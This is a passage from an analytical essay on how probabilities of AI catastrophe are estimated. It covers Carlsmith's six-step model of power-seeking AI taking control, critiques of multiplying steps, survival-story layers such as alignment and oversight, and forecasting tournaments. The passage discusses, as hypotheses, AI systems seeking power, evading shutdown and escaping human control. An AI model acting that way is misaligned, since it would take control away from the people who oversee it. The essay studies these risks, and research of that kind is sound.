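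The dispute is unresolved, but it concerns probabilities far smaller than the ones people state for AI:

| What the probability refers to | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| AI takeover within a year, according to Christiano | nearer 1 in 10 than 1 in 100 |
| Buffon's cutoff | 1 in 10,000 |
| One person's share in the example of 10,000 people | 1 in 1 million |
| The decisive vote among ten million voters | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
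| A "planet killer" asteroid impact in a century | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| Monton's cutoff | 1 in 2 quadrillion |
| The promise made by Bostrom's mugger | 1 in 10 quadrillion |
| The devil's last ticket | 1 in 5 sextillion |

Buffon's cutoff would rule out one person's share, along with voting and watching for asteroids, but not a 1 percent risk of catastrophe. A critic would have to divide an estimate of 5 percent by 100 trillion to bring it down to Monton's cutoff.

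These rules also depend only on how small a probability is, not on the evidence for it. A 5 percent estimate based on a hunch is just as far above the cutoff as one based on a century of data. In 2015 the forum post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* already criticized the use of "Pascal's mugging" for any argument with a low probability and high stakes.

### Cutting a weakly supported estimate

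Some people who call AI risk Pascalian are objecting to laws based on numbers that nobody can check, rather than to the size of the probability. A commenter on *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* proposed using the word in roughly this way. On this view, we should accept a one-in-a-trillion chance that a new asteroid survey would avert extinction if good astronomical models supported that figure. A probability would be Pascalian if somebody had more or less made it up and it could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. The commenter thought that a careful reasoner should usually discount such a number heavily.

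This is the best version of the charge. One reason for the discount is the optimizer's curse, which *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* also describes. Suppose a donor roughly estimates how much good each of a hundred projects would do and picks the one with the highest estimate. That project is probably good, but its estimate is likely to be too high, and the rougher the estimates, the larger the error tends to be. This is a good reason to distrust the figure for any project that seems to reduce AI risk by a lot. It is a weaker reason to distrust an estimate of the risk itself, because nobody picked AI catastrophe from a list in the same way, although the people who fear it most may be the most likely to publish their estimates.

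The post on small probabilities accepts that someone who finds the whole subject outlandish might cut estimates of AI risk by orders of magnitude. But it argues that they should then use the resulting all-things-considered estimate like any other, without penalizing it again for being Pascalian.

Large cuts to an estimated risk are harder to justify than they sound. Suppose an argument gives a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, and a reader wants to lower that to below 1 in 10,000, the level at which Buffon would disregard a risk. By the formula that Ord and colleagues applied to the collider, the reader must give the argument less than a 1 in 500 chance of being sound, even if they would put the risk at zero if the argument is unsound, because 0.05 ÷ 500 is 0.0001. That requires great confidence, yet many of the same critics say nobody knows enough about the subject to be confident.

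A critic might still be able to defend a low probability by showing, for example, that AI systems will remain dependent on people for power and repairs, or that the people giving high estimates have all relied on the same mistaken assumption. Others could check either argument, but comparing the worry to a mugging gives no reason to think the probability is low.

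## Multiplying steps to reach a probability of AI catastrophe

Nobody can check an estimate of AI risk that is only a number. One remedy is to break the catastrophe into steps, give each step a probability and multiply the probabilities. Readers who disagree with the result can then find the step they dispute and put in their own figure. But the result also depends on how many steps the list contains and what it leaves out, so a small probability doesn't always mean that somebody has judged the catastrophe unlikely.

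### Carlsmith's six steps

For three events A, B and C, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier events have happened. If a train has an 80 percent chance of running, and a passenger on it would have a 50 percent chance of making a connection, the passenger's overall chance of making the connection is 40 percent.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses this rule to estimate the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Joseph Carlsmith wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. It concerns systems that make and carry out plans, understand what power over people would let them do, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or military strategy. Such systems may seek power because it helps with almost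 any goal.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier steps hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
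| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called the figures unstable. Using low and high values for the steps gave totals from about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He also had doubts that weren't about any particular step. The whole story seemed to him "a very specific way things could go", and most of the people he discussed it with were already worried about AI. He tried to allow for these doubts in his figures, so the 5 percent is partly an all-things-considered estimate.

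In May 2022 he added a note that his total had risen above 10 percent, but he didn't change the figures for the steps. Someone who now considers the first two steps certain and keeps his other four figures gets a total of 9.9 percent.

Twelve people who reviewed the report gave totals of their own, from about 1 in 5 million to more than 77 percent. The table shows five of them, the philosopher David Thorstad and the researchers Ben Garfinkel, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, alongside the original:

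| | Feasible | Incentives | Safe systems harder | Major damage | Lasting loss of power | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
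| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

Garfinkel and Aschenbrenner both reached estimates of about half a percent, but for different reasons. Garfinkel thought developers might find it easy to select for systems that don't seek power. Aschenbrenner kept the original 40 percent for that step, but gave a takeover only a 50 percent chance of being a catastrophe, because the systems' values might be only slightly off, or even better than human ones. Readers can see from the separate steps, but not from the final estimates alone, that Garfinkel should raise his estimate more than Aschenbrenner in response to evidence that training fails to remove power-seeking.

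Most of the gap between Thorstad's and Carlsmith's estimates comes from two steps. Thorstad gave 0.1 percent to the claim that safe systems would be much harder to build, and 0.5 percent to a lasting loss of power, while Carlsmith gave 40 percent to each. Together, these two changes make the final probability 32,000 times smaller. In the review, Thorstad asked for a better argument for instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of the leading defences establishes a version of the thesis strong enough for the power-seeking argument. If that is right, readers should trust the argument less. But the lack of a good defence doesn't show that the thesis is false, and a figure as low as 0.1 percent needs separate support.

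### The multiple-stage fallacy

Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44 percent, yet his overall estimate was 65 percent. He worried partly about what Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Yudkowsky argues that anyone can make an event look improbable by listing enough stages and giving each a probability that sounds reasonable. His example is a 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver named six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50 percent each, Trump's chance came to about 2 percent, but he won the nomination the next year.

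One upset can't refute a 2 percent forecast, but people can underestimate a candidate's chances at later stages by ignoring what surviving the earlier ones shows about the candidate. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 90 percent chance of surviving each of six stages, or weak, with a 10 percent chance. The chance of surviving the first stage is 50 percent. A candidate who survives it is probably strong, so the chance at the next stage is 82 percent, and it keeps rising towards 90 percent with each stage survived. The chance of surviving all six is about 27 percent, whereas using 50 percent for every stage gives 1.6 percent.

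The steps to an AI catastrophe could be linked in the same way. If AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage by seeking power, then they are probably harder to control, or governments are worse at responding, than most people expected. The probability assigned to the next step should reflect that. Carlsmith knew about this problem and warned that people may find it hard to imagine having learned that the earlier steps were true.

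People also hesitate to give any step a very high probability. A commenter on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* pointed out that one could easily add dozens of steps, such as the universe not having been destroyed by false vacuum decay (a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state). If someone is too modest to go above 99 percent, ten such steps cut the total by about a tenth. In principle, splitting a step doesn't change the total, because a 95 percent step can become five smaller steps of about 99 percent each. But someone who never goes above 90 percent will get at most 59 percent for the same five steps.

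The usual reply is that direct estimates have the opposite weakness. A vivid story about the future can seem likely even though each added detail makes it less likely, and listing the steps makes those details explicit. In a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith accepted that the worry about multiplying steps was real but did not think the solution was to stop breaking claims into parts. He also rewrote the argument with three steps, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. This is a weak check, because he had become used to thinking in terms of the original six steps.

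Nate Soares, another reviewer, also used a shorter list. He gave 85 percent to the first step, 95 percent to a version of the step about safe systems being harder to build, and 95 percent to everything after that, which comes to 77 percent. He also thought the original list framed the question backwards, because humanity survives only if several things all go right. If survival required six successes with an 80 percent chance each, its probability would be 26 percent, and the risk of catastrophe would be 74 percent. Pessimists can therefore commit the multiple-stage fallacy too, since reluctance to give high probabilities to the steps on a list like this makes the risk look larger.

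### Four chances to survive

Three philosophers have proposed a list on which a single success is enough. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four layers of protection:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
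- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

They argue that each layer has its own weakness. Money and talent are pouring into AI, and no single country can stop the race. Powerful systems may compete with people for resources, and oversight would have to work almost perfectly for a very long time.

Cappelen and colleagues compare the situation to tossing up to four coins, each with its own bias. Humanity survives as soon as one lands heads and dies only if all four land tails. The chance of destruction is therefore the product of the chances that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed:

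| Chance that technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight hold | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|
| 90% each | 0.01% |
| 50% each | 6.25% |
| 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 21.6% |
| 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 47.9% |
| 10% each | 65.6% |

The optimist in the top row estimates a risk 6,561 times smaller than the pessimist in the bottom row does. (The paper mistakenly applies this ratio to the chance of survival, which is only about three times greater for the optimist.) Small disagreements about the layers therefore lead to very large disagreements about the risk.

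Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, at least about 5 percent. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80 percent can stay below 5 percent only if alignment or oversight has at least a 75 percent chance of saving humanity in the remaining cases. They consider this a strong view to hold. But a 50 percent chance that alignment works, and a 50 percent chance that oversight works if alignment fails, together give 75 percent, and neither is a strong assumption. The 80 percent for the plateaus is a stronger one, since their time frame is a few thousand years.

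Adding entries to this list of survival stories or to Carlsmith's list of steps lowers the estimated risk, because a survival story is one more way to avoid catastrophe and a step is one more thing that has to go wrong before it happens. If every entry gets 50 percent, three entries give a risk of 12.5 percent, four give 6.25 percent and five give about 3 percent, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

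Dung, a philosopher who wrote a commentary on the survival stories, explains that a chain of steps to disaster describes only some of the ways disaster could happen, so its total is a lower bound on the probability of disaster. A list of survival stories may leave out some of the ways humanity could survive, so its total is an upper bound. Dung recommends using both, since a lower bound above the upper bound reveals a mistake. For example, someone who agreed with Lifland's 30 percent and also gave each survival layer 50 percent would have to revise at least one estimate. The totals are bounds only if the figures for the listed entries are right.

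The similarity between Carlsmith's 5 percent and the 6.25 percent for survival stories isn't evidence for either figure. Carlsmith's covers one kind of disaster up to 2070, while the other covers thousands of years, includes the misuse of AI by terrorists, and is calculated from 50 percent probabilities that are only illustrative.

Dung's main example of a missing survival story is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some or all of which don't share human goals. If one tried to seize control, the others might stop it, much as no single person has been able to take over the world. In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agreed to add this as a fifth story. Giving it a 50 percent chance would halve the 6.25 percent probability of catastrophe, while giving it a 10 percent chance would lower that probability only to 5.6 percent.

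They also agreed that their method gives an upper bound in principle, but doubted that the bound is much too high. Someone estimating whether a friend will come to a party can list illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, and will rarely be surprised by a reason that isn't on the list. The comparison assumes a lot, because people have learned from many parties why guests stay away, while nobody has watched a civilisation survive the arrival of extremely powerful AI.

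### When one failure makes the next more likely

Grossi accepts the formula for the four layers but questions the 50 percent figures used in it. If AI becomes extremely powerful, the best way to oversee it may be to use other AI systems. That only works if those systems are aligned, so this kind of oversight is unavailable once alignment has failed.

Suppose that half of oversight's 50 percent chance came from methods that need aligned AI. Without them, oversight has a 25 percent chance of working and a 75 percent chance of failing:

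0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4 percent

Grossi calls this a rise of roughly 33 percent from 6.25 percent, but it is a rise of 50 percent. He then adds that a ban on research is a crude form of oversight, and that it is also unavailable by this stage. If aligned AI, a ban and all other methods each supplied a third of the original 50 percent chance that oversight works, losing the first two leaves about 17 percent. Oversight then fails 83 percent of the time, and the total probability is 10.4 percent.

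These corrections are needed only if the person who gave oversight 50 percent forgot to assume that the earlier layers had failed. The formula requires a figure that already takes this into account, and someone who supplied one shouldn't cut it again. Grossi also uses the principle of indifference to divide oversight into equal parts, so 9.4 and 10.4 percent are no better supported than 6.25 percent. But he has identified a mistake that people are likely to make. People make a similar mistake in the example of the strong and weak candidates, when they forget what the earlier stages would have taught them. Both mistakes make the total too low because they ignore the link between stages.

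The model also treats each layer as either holding or failing, but a failed attempt can do damage of its own. Grossi imagines that an accident frightens governments into restricting AI, and research loses its funding. A powerful system arrives later anyway, mostly by improving itself, and the methods for controlling it are out of date. The system might also learn from historical records that people had tried to prevent its existence, and treat them as a threat. This is an example of option uncertainty, because nobody can be sure what attempting a ban will lead to. If a failed ban cut oversight's chance of success from 50 to 30 percent, the total probability would be 8.75 percent instead of 6.25. The list would need separate entries for a ban that nobody tried and a ban that failed to account for this difference.

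### An entry for everything else

The list might also be incomplete, which Grossi calls state-space uncertainty. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that readers could add a catch-all layer for "other survival stories".

Grossi shows how much the result depends on the catch-all. If the catch-all gets 50 percent, the risk falls from 6.25 to 3.1 percent. If it turns out to contain four separate survival stories, and each gets 50 percent, the risk falls to 0.39 percent. Because nobody knows how many stories the catch-all contains, Grossi thinks there is no sensible basis for giving it a number or even a range. We can only state the risk under a given assumption about the catch-all. The unknown stories might also affect the layers already on the list, in ways that nobody can estimate.

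Dung makes the related objection that people can't judge the probability of a collection of scenarios if they have no idea what is in it. An estimate improves when someone thinks of a particular scenario and considers how likely it is. Adding a line for "all other scenarios" makes the list logically complete but gives people no new scenario to consider.

The fall to 0.39 percent has the same flaw as saying that nobody knows what will happen and so it'll be fine. The more unknown ways to survive a person allows for, the safer humanity appears to be. There could just as well be unknown ways to die. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that some unlisted event destroys humanity even though one of the layers seemed to have held. The 6.25 percent then becomes

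6.25 + (0.1 × 93.75) = 15.6 percent

Including the four hidden survival stories still leaves the total risk just over 10 percent. When the listed risk is small, an unlisted route to disaster can change the total more than an unlisted route to safety, because the risk has more room to rise than to fall. The collider formula gave a similar result, with most of the risk coming from the possibility that the argument was wrong.

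### The typical result and the average result

In the examples so far, each step had a single probability. In 2022 Alex Bates, a health economist, looked at what happens when people are unsure of those probabilities. Bates surveyed 42 people from online forums that discuss AI risk, using questions based on Carlsmith's steps but without the 2070 deadline. A computer then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times.

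About half the results were below 3 percent, and roughly one in twenty was above 50 percent. Bates summarized them as a risk of about 1.6 percent and argued that people who worry about AI had been overestimating the risk. He proposed to "dissolve" AI risk with the same method that Sandberg, Ord and Eric Drexler had earlier used to dissolve the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any sign of aliens.

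A smaller example shows what the method does. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, each with a probability of either 10 or 90 percent, and nobody can tell which. There are four equally likely cases:

| Step one | Step two | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 9% |
| 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

The median probability of catastrophe is 9 percent, so the typical case is fairly safe, but the mean is 25 percent. In 400 such worlds, with 100 of each of the four kinds, about 1 + 9 + 9 + 81 = 100 would end in catastrophe. Someone who doesn't know which kind of world they live in should therefore put the chance at 25 percent.

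Multiplying the average for each step, 50 percent by 50 percent, also gives 25 percent. If the uncertainties about the steps are independent, spreading out the figures around those averages doesn't change the mean of the product. It does lower the median, because one low probability is enough to make the product low.

Bates's 1.6 percent is a geometric mean of the odds, a kind of average that is less affected by a few very high results. The ordinary mean of the same 5,000 results was about 9.6 percent. Bates considered both averages defensible and cared more about the spread than about any single figure. But 9.6 percent is the better estimate of how likely the catastrophe is.

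Even that may be too low. The mean is about 17 percent when each person's answers are kept together instead of mixed with other people's. A commenter on Bates's essay explained the difference with two imaginary forecasters. Aida gives each of six steps a probability of 10 percent, and Bjorn gives each 99 percent. Their overall probabilities are one in a million and about 94 percent, which average 47 percent. If a computer instead picks one of their answers at random for each step, the mean is only 2.6 percent. Mixing their answers makes sense only if Bjorn being right about one step is no evidence that he is right about the next.

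The spread is still useful for planning research. If the world is probably either fairly safe or very dangerous, finding out which may be more useful than refining the average. Judging by the survey, a good place to start is whether people could stop an AI system that had already acquired substantial resources. Self-described experts thought about three in four attempts would fail, while other respondents thought about half would.

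Bates's method deals with parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the numbers that go into a model. It can't deal with structural uncertainty, or doubt about the model itself, because all 5,000 results came from the same list of steps. Drawing more random samples wouldn't add any route to catastrophe that the list leaves out. Bates recognised this limit and noted, for example, that the list assumes only one dangerous AI system. If ten systems each had an independent 1.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance would be about 15 percent. Bates also tried merging some steps, which produced fewer extremely low results, but the shorter list had the same gaps.

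### Which of the low figures are judgements

A low total reflects a judgement about AI if it would stay low when someone merged or split the steps and reconsidered the figures. Thorstad's estimate meets this condition, because its two very low steps give a risk of 1 in 200,000 even if the other four are set to 100 percent. That may be overconfident, but the length of the list isn't the cause. The estimates of 0.4 and 0.5 percent from Garfinkel and Aschenbrenner are more exposed to the multiple-stage fallacy, since neither gave any step less than 15 percent and their low totals come from multiplying several moderate probabilities.

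The 6.25 percent for four survival layers and the 0.39 percent for eight are artefacts of how many layers were listed, since each was simply assigned 50 percent. Bates's 1.6 percent comes largely from the choice of average. Carlsmith gave reasons for each of his figures, and his three-step version agreed with the original, so his 5 percent is a real judgement that the risk is fairly low. But missing routes to disaster and overlooked links between the steps would raise it, and he soon doubled it himself. The optimist's one in ten thousand would also be a judgement if someone could defend a 90 percent chance of each layer holding after all the earlier ones had failed.

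## The 2022 existential risk forecasting tournament: what its small numbers can and cannot show

The step-by-step estimates of AI risk came mainly from philosophers and AI researchers. In a 2022 tournament, the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute asked people with a record in forecasting about human extinction. About half of the participants were superforecasters, who had done exceptionally well in tournaments on short-term, mostly geopolitical questions. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent, while AI experts gave 3 percent.

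Both figures are judgements that extinction is unlikely. Superforecasters earned their record on other kinds of question, so that record does not make their 0.38 percent a measurement. Most of what the institute has learned since 2022 concerns the separate question of whether anyone can forecast extinction.

### How the tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023), a post written jointly with the institute, lists 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, though some accounts swap the two numbers. The experts worked in various fields related to existential risk, so only some of them specialised in AI.

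Participants first made their forecasts alone. Over three further stages they worked in teams, mostly by exchanging written comments online, and could revise their forecasts. The institute paid bonuses for accuracy and for persuasive explanations.

Forecasters in the tournament estimated the probability of catastrophe, defined as the death of at least 10 percent of the world's population within five years, and of extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. Neither definition covers a future in which billions of people survive but permanently lose control to AI systems. Carlsmith's estimate of 5 percent includes that outcome, so it isn't directly comparable with the tournament's figures.

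The organisers could score a question about 2024 by waiting two years. For distant questions, they rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. This is meant to make participants think carefully about the question itself when they can't otherwise guess what other careful people will conclude. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this has worked in some real settings, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies. But the method assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, and that they have no easier way to predict each other. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the first assumption for AI extinction, because there is so little evidence to find. The second would fail in any repeat of the tournament, since everyone could start from the medians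 published after the first one, and the forecasts might then converge even if nobody had learned anything.

### The figures for AI

| Chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |

The two groups' medians differ by a factor of eight, but the AI experts' upper and lower quartiles differ by a factor of 48. At least a quarter of the AI experts gave a lower probability than the median superforecaster. The median also doesn't show how high some of the answers were. If a quarter of the experts said 12 percent or more and another quarter said between 3 and 12, the average for all the experts must have been at least about 3.8 percent.

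The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from any cause at 1 percent and the median expert put it at 6 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. For catastrophe, the figures were 9 and 20 percent. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons. This suggests that some of the disagreement about AI risk comes from different views of how fragile the world is in general.

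The organisers had hoped that discussion would bring the two groups' estimates closer. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director said that the superforecasters' estimate for AI started at 0.5 percent and the AI experts' at 6 percent. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' estimate was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger put little weight on the change, partly because news about AI during those months could have caused it.

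Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, concluded that neither side had materially changed the other's views in four months. They suggest that people looked for evidence confirming what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions where they would not soon be proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

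Participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. The scoring may partly explain this pattern, which would weaken it as evidence for the lower estimates. People often assume that others think as they do, so someone whose view is near the middle of the group will predict the group's forecasts better than someone with an extreme view, whichever of them is right about extinction.

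The selection of participants may have pushed the experts' figures up. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. One commenter on the institute's announcement noted that 51 percent of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. These are reasons to doubt that 3 percent represents AI experts in general, but a possible bias doesn't show what the right figure would be.

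### Unlikely by 2100, or unlikely at all?

The institute then ran a smaller project to find out why people disagreed so much about AI. It brought together 22 people, classing half as concerned and half as sceptical, and many spent between 50 and 100 hours on the subject. The concerned group put the risk by 2100 at 25 percent and the sceptics put it at 0.1 percent. By the end they largely understood each other's arguments, Karger said, but hardly anyone had changed their mind.

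The two groups agreed about much more than these figures suggest. Both thought it likely that AI systems would outperform humans in at least 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics put the chance at 90 percent and the concerned group at 88 percent. The institute also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction and cases where AI led to the loss of at least half the population and a large fall in well-being. The concerned group put the chance of such an outcome at 40 percent and the sceptics at 30 percent.

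So the sceptics' 0.1 percent is largely a judgement about timing. Quoting it without the date wrongly suggests that they thought the outcome was unlikely ever to happen, not just unlikely this century. This matters for policy because a danger that is centuries away is still a danger, but it leaves more time for research.

The project also looked for events before 2030 that would help settle the dispute. Answering the best question it found would narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point. Another question was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and evade attempts to shut it down. The sceptics gave this about a 1 percent chance, but said it would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 percent. If it doesn't happen, they learn almost nothing, because they already expected that.

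### From 5 percent to 1 in 15 million

The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public. When it asked for percentages, the median answer was 5 percent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fall between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

The institute then surveyed the same people again, this time giving them about ten examples of events with known odds, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asking them to state each risk as a "1-in-X" chance. The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. With eight billion people alive, the earlier AI estimate implies 160 million expected deaths and the new one about 270.

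The new form changed both the number format and the examples next to it, so nobody can tell from this survey which mattered more. People mostly see percentages used for fairly likely events, as in weather reports and election forecasts. Someone who wants to say "very unlikely" in that format may write 1 or 2 percent without meaning to claim a chance as high as one in fifty. Odds such as 1 in 10 million remind people of lotteries. In a later survey, the institute removed the rarest examples from the list, and several people chose the lowest number still on it. They may have held much the same belief throughout and expressed it with whatever number was on the form.

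An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, commenting personally on its announcement, thought that this probably affected the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts had already formed views on these risks and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. The tournament's figures give this view some support, since being asked for a percentage didn't stop a quarter of the superforecasters from giving estimates for AI too small to be visible on a graph.

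Another commenter replied that "less" could still be a lot. The second format lowered the public's median for AI by a factor of 600,000. If it lowered the superforecasters' median by a factor of only 1,000, that median would fall from 0.38 percent to about 1 in 260,000. In 2024 Karger said that the institute hadn't yet tried the second format on superforecasters or experts. The odds format could also mislead people, because they see a list of rare accidents and are asked to add extinction to it.

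Researchers can study this with rare events whose frequency they know. In the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that a given American would die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million, then changed her answer to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. The true figure was around 1 in 50,000. The lightning example raised her estimate and made it more accurate, whereas the examples in the public survey lowered people's estimates.

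Morris describes two tests the institute planned. One would check whether forecasters' judgements about tiny probabilities contradict each other, and the other would use simulated worlds in which the researchers know the right answer. Morris also warns that people tend to ignore very small chances until someone asks about them, and then to exaggerate them. By September 2024 a large experiment was under way. Some ways of asking seemed to produce more accurate answers, but Karger had data from only a few hundred people and didn't know whether the result would last. About a year later, the institute still listed better methods for low-probability forecasts among its forthcoming work.

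### The questions that have been settled

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
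|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and that both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and there the experts were further off. For instance, machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts'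 was 0.60 million.

Individual participants did not beat a simple rule that predicts no change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. This is a reason to be cautious about using such scores to judge people's views on extinction, because a rule that always predicts no change gives a catastrophe no chance at all, yet scores well until one happens.

The gold medal is evidence against the 2.3 percent forecast but doesn't refute it, since about one in 43 events given that probability should happen. A reader who began with equal trust in the two groups' forecasts of the medal should now give the experts' 8.6 percent about 3.7 times as much weight as the other group's 2.3 percent (8.6 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 3.7).

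Doing the same for all four outcomes and multiplying the results gives a factor of about 65. Multiplying assumes that the outcomes were independent, but all four resulted from language models improving faster than most people expected. Together they should count for little more than one surprise, so the correct factor is well below 65. Even so, the superforecasters' 2022 beliefs about the speed of AI progress now look worse than the experts'.

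It is harder to draw conclusions about extinction from this. Someone whose low estimate depended on AI developing slowly should raise it. When the institute asked the superforecasters to assume that human-level or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate to about 1 percent, which was still only a third of the AI experts' original 3 percent. The remaining difference is about questions that no mathematics contest can test, such as whether people would keep control of very capable systems and whether systems that escaped control would kill everyone.

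The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So neither the worried participants nor the unworried ones have been clearly more accurate so far. This doesn't show that their long-term forecasts are worthless, since a forecaster can be good at one kind of question and bad at another.

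More questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent.

### How forecasts of AI have changed since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which is more current than the tournament. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares answers from the summer of 2025 with those from April and May 2026. Panelists used a ten-point scale to estimate how much AI would affect society by 2040. The scale places credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, and agriculture at level 9.

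| Average expected impact of AI by 2040 | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The superforecasters' forecasts of AI's impact rose most and nearly caught up with the experts'. In 2025 they most often chose credit cards as the likeliest match for AI's impact, and by 2026 they most often chose electricity. Their median date for human-level AI, defined as a system that beats the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050. Individual forecasts changed more than the average suggests, because 15 percent of panelists raised their forecast of AI's impact by more than a point and 11 percent lowered theirs by as much.

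AI progress was catching up with some forecasts while the panel was still answering. One question was about the length of the longest software tasks that an AI system could complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

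In 2025 the panel's experts gave a 60 percent chance that AI would help to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous unsolved questions in mathematics, by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, found by about 10,000 AI agents. The experts had thought a solution more likely than not, but it probably came sooner than they expected. If the chance was the same every year, their forecast works out at about 6 percent a year, or about 7 percent by September 2026. That is slightly lower than the 8.6 percent that the experts in the tournament had given the olympiad medal.

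These results are not a new estimate of extinction risk, because the scale measures how large AI's effects will be, not whether they will be good. Someone can come to expect much larger effects from AI without becoming more afraid of it. Seventy percent of the superforecasters and 58 percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years.

### Records on likely events and beliefs about rare ones

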